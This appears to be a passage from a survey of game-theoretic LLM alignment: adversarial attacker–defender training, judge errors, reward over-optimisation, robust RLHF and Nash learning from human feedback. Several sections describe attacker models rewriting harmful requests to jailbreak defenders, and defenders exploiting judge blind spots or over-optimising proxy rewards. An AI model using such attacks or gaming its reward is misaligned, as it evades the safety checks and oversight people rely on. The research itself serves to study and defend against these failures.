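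AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and defender, because Paulus and colleagues think a model able to write attacks is unsafe as a defender. The attacker rewrites each request in two ways, and the defender answers each version twice. A judge discards rewrites that change the request's meaning, then picks the better answer to each version and the more successful attack. The judge only makes comparisons, which language models do more reliably than giving scores. Training then makes the preferred outputs more likely relative to the rejected ones.

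Paulus and colleagues show that this game has a unique equilibrium, in which the defender's policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid c,s,x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(c,s,x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Here *s* is the original request, *c* records whether it was harmful, *x* is the rewritten version, *R* is the defender's reward and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is a weaker safety claim than Theorem 1, because any unsafe answer the starting model might give still has some probability. The formula also depends on *s* and *c*, but the real defender sees only *x*. Its best answer therefore depends on how often the attacker's policy would send *x* with harmful intent.

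In tests with GPT-4o as the main judge, AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks. The next table gives percentages. GCG is an attack that uses a model's internal workings to find effective, often unreadable strings of characters, and ArenaHard measures the quality of ordinary answers.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak attacks | PAIR attacks | GCG attacks | Harmless requests answered | ArenaHard |
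|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 69.6 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 8.5 | 7.2 | 25.3 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, original | 58.6 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 98.8 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 11.5 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, AdvGame | 6.4 | 9.1 | 24.4 | 69.9 | 41.0 |

AdvGame had no clear advantage against GCG, because its penalty keeps the attacker close to ordinary language. The comparison with Self-RedTeam is also uneven, since AdvGame could use up to 768 GPU-hours per run and Self-RedTeam used at most about 16. Paulus and colleagues trained the Llama version of Self-RedTeam themselves, and it answered a far smaller share of harmless requests than the 93.6% Liu and colleagues reported for theirs.

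The change in payoffs probably explains only part of the gain. One variant of AdvGame keeps its payoffs and separate models but learns from numerical scores, as Self-RedTeam does. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded against this variant's Qwen defender 22.3% of the time, roughly midway between the rates for the two systems on a proportional scale. In experiments that changed one part of AdvGame at a time, the success rate was 16.6% with an attacker that never learned to attack better, 30.8% when the judge scored answers separately, and 49.5% when the latest models generated the training examples instead of a running average of recent ones. Training the attacker to improve did help, but less than either of the other two design choices.

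### Training a filter, and longer conversations

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DuoGuard, in which the defender is a small classifier that filters harmful text and its opponent generates examples to train it. A filter over-refuses when it raises false alarms, flagging harmless text as harmful. The researchers measured performance by F1, which falls both when a filter misses harmful text and when it raises false alarms. DuoGuard beat the much larger LlamaGuard3 by more than 10% on average across English, French, Spanish and German.

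The Red Teaming Game, from *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023), models longer conversations, which Self-RedTeam does not cover. Several attackers face a defender over many turns. The solution is an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε in total payoff by changing only its own policy.

### Mistaken judges and narrow attackers

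All these payoffs come from a judge that can be wrong. If the judge misses some kind of harmful answer, the attacker gets no reward for provoking it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it, so further play does not expose the problem. If the judge mistakes a kind of harmless request for a harmful one, the defender learns to refuse those requests.

Liu and colleagues checked whether their models had merely learned WildGuard's quirks. They trained a Qwen model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and it did at least as well when tested with WildGuard: WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 44.1% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the model trained with WildGuard. Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and found that Self-RedTeam reduced the Qwen model's WildJailbreak failures by 41%, close to the 43% that Liu and colleagues had measured. These results are good evidence that the gains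 do not depend on one judge, but they would not reveal an error that all three judges share.

Over-optimising for a judge is still a danger. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score answers one at a time, both players' rewards looked better during training, but the trained defender was less safe and less useful in separate tests.

A defender also learns only from the attacks it meets. In Self-RedTeam, Llama's safety training carried over into its attacking role, and it refused to write roughly a quarter of the attacks. Paulus and colleagues avoided this by using a version of Llama without safety training as the attacker, but prompts that ask the defender to play an unrestricted character still worked 42.0% of the time, down from 49.3%.

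They think a narrow attacker also explains why their Llama defender refused so many harmless requests. The attacker rarely managed to write harmless requests that looked like attacks, so the defender had little practice answering them. They suggest adding ready-made requests of this kind to the training data.

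## Robust optimisation when the reward itself is uncertain

In the games of the last two sections, the opponent chooses an input, and the classifier's loss or the judge's verdict determines the payoff. In another group of proposals, Nature chooses the payoff from an ambiguity set of rewards around the learned reward.

### Reward over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised too hard against an estimated reward. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies, either by reinforcement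 learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point (the same measure of distance that the RLHF penalty uses). The gold score's gain closely followed

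$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then confirmed it with *n* up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

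Independent, normally distributed noise added to the gold score cannot explain the fall. If the proxy's errors were of this kind, choosing answers by proxy score would select partly for high noise, but the gold score would still rise on average, though more slowly. The errors must follow some other pattern, perhaps growing as answers become less like those the proxy was trained on.

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, RLHF's usual safeguard, the KL penalty, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a given amount of data allows a policy to move. In their model the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting policy is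 at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

*K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to one chosen without knowledge of the rewards cannot be very selective. The second applies because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the best of that many random draws improves only slowly as the number of draws rises. With *p* = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the second limit by 37%. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting *K* grow with the logarithm of *M*.

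They tested the predicted dependence on *M* with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log *M* explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two, though they do rule out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*.

A limit on distance reduces the damage a mistaken reward can do, but the policy is still optimised for that reward within the limit. Robust methods instead change the reward itself.

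### Pessimism from several reward models

One way to get a set of possible rewards is to train several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. A single model that greatly overrates an answer can inflate the average. Using the lowest score avoids this problem as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer, but it can be so conservative that performance suffers.

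Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one game. For each answer, the reward models' scores form a distribution *p*. Nature replaces it with a worse distribution *Q* and pays a price β for each unit of KL divergence between them. The resulting worst-case reward is

$$\tilde r = \min_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

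When the penalty β for changing *p* is very large, Nature leaves *p* alone and the result is the average score. As β approaches zero, Nature puts all the probability on the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule.

Suppose eight of ten models give an answer 1 and two give it 0, so the mean is 0.8 and the variance 0.16.

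| Price β | Exact worst-case reward | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

At the lowest price in the table, the variance rule gives a reward far below all ten scores in the ensemble, so no weighted average of them could be that low.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the learned reward in best-of-*n* sampling. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) trains the policy on an objective that balances its performance under the main reward model with its worst performance across a set of reward models.

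The phrase "distributionally robust RLHF" often refers to robustness to changes in the data rather than to uncertainty about the reward. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) lets Nature shift the mix of prompts and preference data. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) also protects against shifts in the preference data, and *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) lets Nature put more weight on the parts of an answer where the training loss is highest. These methods can help a model cope with unfamiliar prompts or users, but changing the mix of prompts will not correct a learned reward that overrates flattery on every prompt.

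### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that pessimism should apply to a policy's regret rather than its reward, so the policy should limit its worst-case regret.

Fix a prompt and list every possible answer. Let *r̂*ᵢ be the learned reward of answer *i* and πᵢ the probability that the policy gives it. Nature may choose any distribution over rewards within a Wasserstein distance δ of the learned reward. (This distance measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.) A policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward of each answer, so Nature's choice reduces to a list of average rewards *s* whose changes from *r̂* add up to at most δ:

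$$U_\delta = \Big\{ s : \sum_i |s_i - \hat r_i| \le \delta \Big\}.$$

Ordinary distributionally robust optimisation maximises the worst-case value:

$$\max_\pi \min_{s\in U_\delta} \sum_i \pi_i s_i \;=\; \max_\pi \Big\{\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i\Big\}.$$

Nature's best move here is to spend the whole budget lowering the reward of the policy's most probable answer. The regret version compares the policy with the best answer under the same *s*:

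$$\min_\pi \max_{s\in U_\delta}\Big\{\max_j s_j - \sum_i \pi_i s_i\Big\} \;=\; \min_\pi \Big\{\delta + \max_i(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i\Big\}.$$

Now Nature does best by raising a single answer's reward by δ. It picks the answer with the largest *r̂*ᵢ − δπᵢ, usually one that scores well but that the policy seldom gives. The policy's loss is then the extra reward it could have earned by giving that answer more often.

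Take two answers with learned rewards 1 and 0.6 and a budget of 1.

| Policy | Probabilities | Average learned reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the score | 100/0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Best worst-case value | 50/50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Best worst-case regret | 70/30 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

If the policy always gives the first answer, Nature can raise the second answer's reward to 1.6, and the regret is 0.6. If the policy splits evenly between the two, Nature raises the first answer's reward to 2, and the policy averages only 1.3, for a regret of 0.7. If the policy gives the first answer 70% of the time, it averages 1.58 when the first answer is worth 2 and 1.18 when the second is worth 1.6, so the regret is 0.42 whichever answer Nature raises.

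Maximising worst-case value leads to an even split because the penalty, δ max πᵢ, depends on how large the highest probability is and not on which answer has it. In this example, once the budget exceeds 0.4, reducing the penalty outweighs the difference in scores, and the policy jumps from 100/0 to 50/50. With more answers, the optimal policy divides probability equally among some number of the top-scoring ones, however much their scores differ. In the regret formula, the scores also determine which answer Nature will raise. The first answer scores higher, so the policy needs more probability on it to limit the possible loss. Above a budget of 0.4, that probability is 0.5 + 0.2/δ, which falls gradually from 1 towards one half as the budget grows.

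Wang and colleagues give a general rule of this kind. Every answer except the top one gets probability (*r̂*ᵢ − *t*)/δ if its score *r̂*ᵢ is above a threshold *t*, and zero otherwise. The top answer gets the remaining probability. As the budget grows, the threshold falls and more answers receive some probability.

They also prove that if the learned reward ranks the answers correctly, even with the wrong numbers, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as that of the worst-case value policy. This is a fair argument for choosing regret over value, but not for using either, because following the score works best when the ranking is correct. If the ranking is wrong, the extra weight on the top answer lowers the true reward. For instance, if the true rewards in the example were 0 and 0.6, the even split would earn 0.3 and the 70/30 policy only 0.18.

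### From the formula to a language model

Nobody can list every answer a language model might give, so Wang and colleagues turn the regret formula into a bonus on sampled answers. They start from GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The new reward for answer *i* is

$$\hat r_i + \delta\,\sigma_i, \qquad \sigma_i \propto \exp\!\big((\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i)/\kappa\big),$$

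where κ controls how widely the method spreads the bonus. The largest bonuses go to answers that score well but have little probability. This is nearly the reverse of an ensemble penalty, which lowers the reward wherever the models disagree. The budget δ increases as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the learned reward is probably less accurate there.

The training method follows the theory only loosely. The theory assumes the policy's probabilities can be set separately for each prompt, but a language model uses the same weights for all prompts. The probability of any complete answer is also so small that δπᵢ would be almost zero, so Wang and colleagues replace πᵢ with the answer's share of the 16 sampled answers' total probability.

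They trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters for 300 updates and repeated each run with five random seeds. For each method, the table gives the largest gain in held-out reward over the untrained policy and the gain in proxy reward at the same point.

| Method | Peak held-out reward | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, spread bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
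| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one sampled answer | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, average minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Optimising for worst-case value did worse than optimising without robustness, even though its performance peaked at about the same distance from the starting policy as that of the best regret method. This fits the criticism that worst-case optimisation is too conservative. But the regret criterion alone does not explain the best result, since the simpler regret method also did worse than GRPO and PPO.

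The held-out reward is the score of a second reward model, so the results do not establish that people would prefer the answers. Wang and colleagues never used this model to update the policy, but they did use it to label the 20,000 pairs of answers on which they fine-tuned the proxy, and to tune their method's settings. A developer can find the peak only by monitoring a better reward than the one used in training, and all the methods can deteriorate if training continues too long.

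The size of the benefit depended on how often the proxy agreed with the held-out model. In the main test, they preferred the same answer in 85.7% of pairs. The methods gave similar results with a proxy that agreed in 95.2% of pairs, because there was little error to guard against. With a proxy that agreed in 73.6%, over-optimisation was more severe and the methods differed more.

### Regret over training environments

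Minimax regret can also help when the reward is correct but training rarely tests whether the policy is pursuing it. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that must find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese.

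Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese that is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, and finding it earns a reward of at most 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward may therefore produce this mouse, which will fail when the cheese is usually elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any proxy goal that differs from the true goal in few enough training situations.

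They propose letting an adversary choose the mazes and training the policy to minimise its largest regret:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \big\{V^*(\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\big\}.$$

*V*(π; θ) is the expected reward of policy π in maze θ, and *V*\*(θ) is the best possible expected reward there. If the policy can see which maze it is in, some policy has zero regret in every maze. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every maze, and so in any mix of mazes it meets later. Maximising worst-case value does not give this guarantee, because an adversary minimising the mouse's reward can pick a maze where the cheese is unreachable. The mouse learns nothing from such a maze, and every policy has zero regret in it.

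Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze:

- **Cheese in the corner:** the cheese is usually in the top left corner.
- **Cheese on a dish:** the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- **Keys and chests:** the mouse needs keys to open chests. Training mazes usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key pays. Test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests.

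They varied the share of training mazes that separated the two goals, from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the policies only on mazes that separated the goals. The baseline drew training mazes at random. Prioritised level replay stored the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trained on those. ACCEL also made small random edits to the stored mazes.

With random training, agents learned the wrong goal unless the revealing mazes made up about 10% of the total, or about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret methods were robust at 1%. The best method, ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, was robust in all three games at every share above zero.

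Exact regret usually can't be calculated, because that requires knowing the best possible result in each maze. The practical version instead used the best result the policy had achieved there. In the keys-and-chests game, the policy rarely did well by chance in the revealing mazes, so this estimate was too low and the adversary failed to select them. As a result, ACCEL did worse than random training. If training contained no revealing mazes, only ACCEL could find any, and only if its edits could create them.

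The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in those rare mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases. Their method therefore complements a robust treatment of the reward but cannot replace it.

### How large should the set be?

In the example with two answers, the 70/30 policy has a regret of at most 0.42 for every reward in the set. If the true rewards are 0 and 1.6, the two changes add up to 2, twice the budget. These rewards are outside the set, and the policy's regret is 1.12. A budget below 0.4 gives no protection, because both robust policies then follow the score.

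If the set is too large, the policy chooses almost uniformly among answers. At a budget of 10, the regret policy in the example gives the two answers probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. As the budget grows without limit, the probabilities of all possible answers become equal, which for a language model would mean random text.

Mandal and colleagues object to robust optimisation over a class of rewards because it is unclear how to choose the class. An ensemble of reward models at least bases the class on data, but its members can share errors, and then the true reward lies outside the range of their scores. Hahami and colleagues stress that a variance penalty helps only if the models disagree most where they are most often wrong. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of disagreement. With five members and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%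 of the true variance.

Wang and colleagues justify their growing budget with an inequality. For any λ > 0, the learned reward's average error on the policy's answers is at most

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big],$$

where *h* is the size of the error on an answer and π₀ is the starting policy. The first term is measurable during training. The second depends on how wrong the learned reward already is on the starting policy's answers, which the learned reward cannot reveal. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating an initial budget by comparing the proxy with a stronger reward model on a small set of prompts. A developer who has nothing more reliable than the proxy to compare it with has to guess.

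## Nash learning from human feedback

The robust methods above adjust a learned reward but still give each answer a single score. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) replace this score with a learned preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for a policy whose answers people would prefer to those of any rival policy.

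### Preferences that no score can represent

Suppose people compare three answers to a prompt, A, B and C. They prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. No scoring of the answers can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average against the other two |
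|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B | 10% | – | 60% | 35% |
| C | 60% | 40% | – | 50% |

RLHF usually fits its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula from assistance games applied to a choice between two answers. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the fitted scores rank the answers by average win rate, so A comes first. The best-fitting scores imply that A beats B about 70% of the time, and that A beats C and C beats B about 60% of the time. The last two predictions are the reverse of what people said. A policy that maximises the score will always answer A, although most people prefer C to A.

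Cycles can arise even when every individual is consistent. In the Condorcet paradox, a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The larger percentages in the table are possible only if some people are inconsistent. Someone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so if everyone were consistent, the three percentages would add up to at most 200%. They add up to 210%, so at least one person in ten must give cyclic answers, perhaps by judging one pair on accuracy and another on clarity.

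### A game between two policies

In the preference game, each player chooses a policy and tries to produce the preferred answer. The first player's payoff is its win rate,

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

and the second player's payoff is 1 minus that. Subtracting ½ from both makes the game zero-sum. The equilibrium policy π\* satisfies

$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac12 \quad\text{for every policy } \pi.$$

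By the minimax theorem, the game has a value, and some policy secures at least that value against every opponent. The value is ½ because a player who copies the opponent's policy wins exactly half the time.

In the example, the equilibrium gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each and C a probability of 2/3. The win rates of the three answers against this mixture are

$$\begin{aligned}
A:&\quad \tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac16(0.9)+\tfrac23(0.4)=0.5\\
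B:&\quad \tfrac16(0.1)+\tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac23(0.6)=0.5\\
C:&\quad \tfrac16(0.6)+\tfrac16(0.4)+\tfrac23(0.5)=0.5
\end{aligned}$$

No single answer beats the mixture, so no policy does either, because every policy is a mixture of the three answers. When three answers form a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. C gets the highest probability because A beats B by the largest margin.

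Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace this solution to 1960s work in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. Social choice theorists call it the minimax winner or the von Neumann winner. If two groups of people have the same minimax winner, so does the combined group, which is useful to developers who merge datasets.

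Cai and colleagues describe the duality gap, a measure of how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the best rival's win rate against the policy minus the policy's lowest win rate against any rival. The gap is 0 for the mixture above and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for a policy that always answers A.

### The effect of the penalty

As in RLHF, developers usually penalise a policy for moving away from a reference model. Munos and colleagues apply the penalty to both players:

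$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(*y*) exp(*P*(*y* ≻ π\*)/τ), and its guarantee becomes

$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - \tau\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

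It can therefore lose to a rival that differs more from the reference model. The next table shows this for the example, with a reference model that gives each answer equal probability.

| Penalty weight τ | A | B | C | Lowest win rate against any policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 13% | 48% | 47% |
| 1 | 36% | 30% | 34% | 41% |

Even a small penalty more than doubles the probability of A, but it barely affects the lowest win rate. Munos and colleagues defend the penalty by arguing that the preference model may be more accurate for answers similar to the reference model's.

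### Nash-MD

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, finds the penalised equilibrium by mirror descent, a method that here multiplies each answer's probability by a factor reflecting how well the answer is doing. Each round has three steps, with a learning rate η that shrinks over time:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference model. The blend's probability for each answer is proportional to π_t(*y*)^(1−ητ) π_ref(*y*)^(ητ).
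2. Work out how often each answer beats an answer drawn from the blend.
3. Multiply the blend's probability for each answer by exp(η × win rate), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is the next policy.

Suppose the policy in the example starts with equal probabilities. A wins 60% of the time against the blend, C wins 50% and B wins 40%, so the first round raises A's probability and lowers B's. This shift increases C's win rate. The pull towards the reference model in step 1 keeps the policy from cycling indefinitely.

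After *T* rounds, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(*T* + 1)). This bound applies to the latest policy, so developers need not store and average old ones. The bound can be loose. With τ = 0.1, it takes 80,000 rounds to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01.

A language model has too many possible answers for these steps, so the practical version samples one answer from the current model and one from a blend of that model with the reference model. The reward, used in ordinary reinforcement learning, is the preference model's probability that the first answer beats the second, minus ½ and minus the penalty. The parameter β sets the reference model's weight in the blend. At β = 0 the model plays against itself, and at β = 1 it learns only to beat the reference model.

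Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning from human feedback on text summarisation, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The reference model was also the starting point for training.

| Trained model | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – |
| Self-play (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD (β = 0.125) | 98.2% | 59.8% |
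| Trained only to beat the starting model (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

None of the 13 other models in the comparison beat Nash-MD with β = 0.125. But the model trained only to beat the starting model, which should have done best against it, did worse against it than the others in the table. So the differences must depend partly on how well training worked, not only on which game each model was trained on. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately, and they say the experiment was not meant to show that their approach is better than RLHF.

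### Policies that play themselves

Swamy and colleagues proved that one policy is enough to find the minimax winner. The game is symmetric, so two players who start with the same policy and use the same learning rule always make the same updates. A developer can therefore train one model instead of two. Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization, samples several outputs from the current policy, compares them, and rewards each one by the share of comparisons it wins. The reward changes as the policy improves, because each output is compared with better ones. In theory, the average of the successive policies approaches the equilibrium.

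The researchers tested the algorithm on small choice problems and simulated robots, but not on language models. When three groups with different preferences formed a cycle over three options, self-play found the minimax winner almost exactly, while training on a reward model typically settled on a single option. On robot tasks with a true reward, self-play learned at least as efficiently as the reward-model method. When the researchers randomly reversed some of the preferences, self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks, perhaps because a reward model averages out such noise.

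*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng et al., 2024) applied self-play to a language model with 7 billion parameters. In each round, the model generates a large batch of answers and GPT-4 judges them. Training then uses only the pairs with a clear winner, making the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one. The model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 7% to 33%. The training pairs also included answers written by GPT-4, so part of this gain may come from imitating a stronger model.

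Many later algorithms are designed to find the same equilibrium. Cai and colleagues list several from 2025 and 2026, including INPO, COMAL and MPO, for which the final policy approaches the equilibrium, not just the average of the policies over training. Another, EGPO, uses an extragradient method, which takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original policy. The update therefore accounts for the opponent's reply, which helps prevent cycling.

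### How common are cycles?

Scores lose much less if majority preferences rarely form cycles. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward function can agree with every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. They simulated different ways a population could divide among the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of these divisions produced a cycle. Their model draws each person's ranking at random, with some answers more likely to rank highly than others. In this model, cycles quickly become almost certain as the number of answers grows.

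As the number of answers *n* grows, the probability that one of them wins a majority against every other also falls towards zero, roughly as 1/√*n* with three people and nearly as fast as 1/*n* with many. These results assume that the best answer is better than the worst by no more than a fixed factor, however large *n* is, but a language model's possible answers range from excellent to gibberish. A cycle affects which answer a good policy gives only if it is among the best few answers, and the theorems do not establish how often that happens.

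Developers often use AI judges instead of people, but these judges can be inconsistent too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured how often judges of long answers preferred one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that such cycles may come from a model switching between several consistent rankings, like those held by the groups of people in the Condorcet paradox.

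### Majorities, minorities and random answers

The equilibrium policy can differ from the RLHF policy even when the preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two people rank three answers X, Y, Z, and three people rank them Z, X, Y. Z is the Condorcet winner because a majority, here 60%, prefers it to each of the others. X has a higher average win rate, 70% compared with Z's 60%, because everyone prefers it to Y. RLHF therefore picks X, while the equilibrium policy picks Z, because it always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. Liu and colleagues regard this as an advantage of the game, which is debatable because two of the five people rank Z last and nobody ranks X last.

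If there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy has to randomise, but only among answers in the Smith set, the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside the group. This rules out an answer that loses to the whole group, but the result can still look odd. In the first example, the policy gives answer B one time in six, although people prefer A to B 90% of the time. The policy includes B because B beats C, which stops a rival policy from winning by always answering C, but this doesn't benefit a user who receives B.

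Munos and colleagues argue that randomising among answers serves diverse groups better. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have different preferences, and the equilibrium gives each of three answers a probability close to one third. These probabilities shift gradually as the group sizes change, whereas RLHF can switch from one answer to another after a tiny change in those sizes.

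But the equilibrium policy does not protect minorities in general. If 51% of people prefer X to Y, it always answers X. One alternative is preference matching, which would give X 51% of the time and Y 49%. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth payoff makes the matching policy the unique equilibrium in every case if the payoff depends only on the preference between two answers and not on how many answers exist.

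The proof by Shi and colleagues covers games without a penalty. A penalised game can match people's preferences if those preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the payoff is log(*P*/(1 − *P*)), τ is 1, and the reference model gives every answer the same probability. No useful language model comes close to meeting the last condition, but Shi and colleagues also point to a modified form of RLHF that does match preferences. Matching makes sense for matters of taste, but if 30% of people prefer a false answer to a factual question, a matching policy will give that answer 30% of the time.

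### Strong preferences and bad outcomes

A win rate ignores how much better the preferred answer is. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer X to Y, and the other 40% find X harmful. X still wins 60% of the time, so a policy choosing between the two always answers X at equilibrium. This is a serious objection to Nash learning, but it also applies to RLHF. In the Bradley–Terry model, a large difference in scores means nearly everyone prefers one answer, even if they prefer it only slightly. Comparisons alone don't record how strongly people feel, so developers would have to collect other data, such as separate ratings of harm.

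Two policies can have the same average win rate even though one of them occasionally does very badly. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, address this with risk-sensitive preference games, which replace the average over the rival's answers with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. Such measures include the average over the worst quarter of outcomes and the exponential formula that Hahami and colleagues used to combine scores from several reward models.

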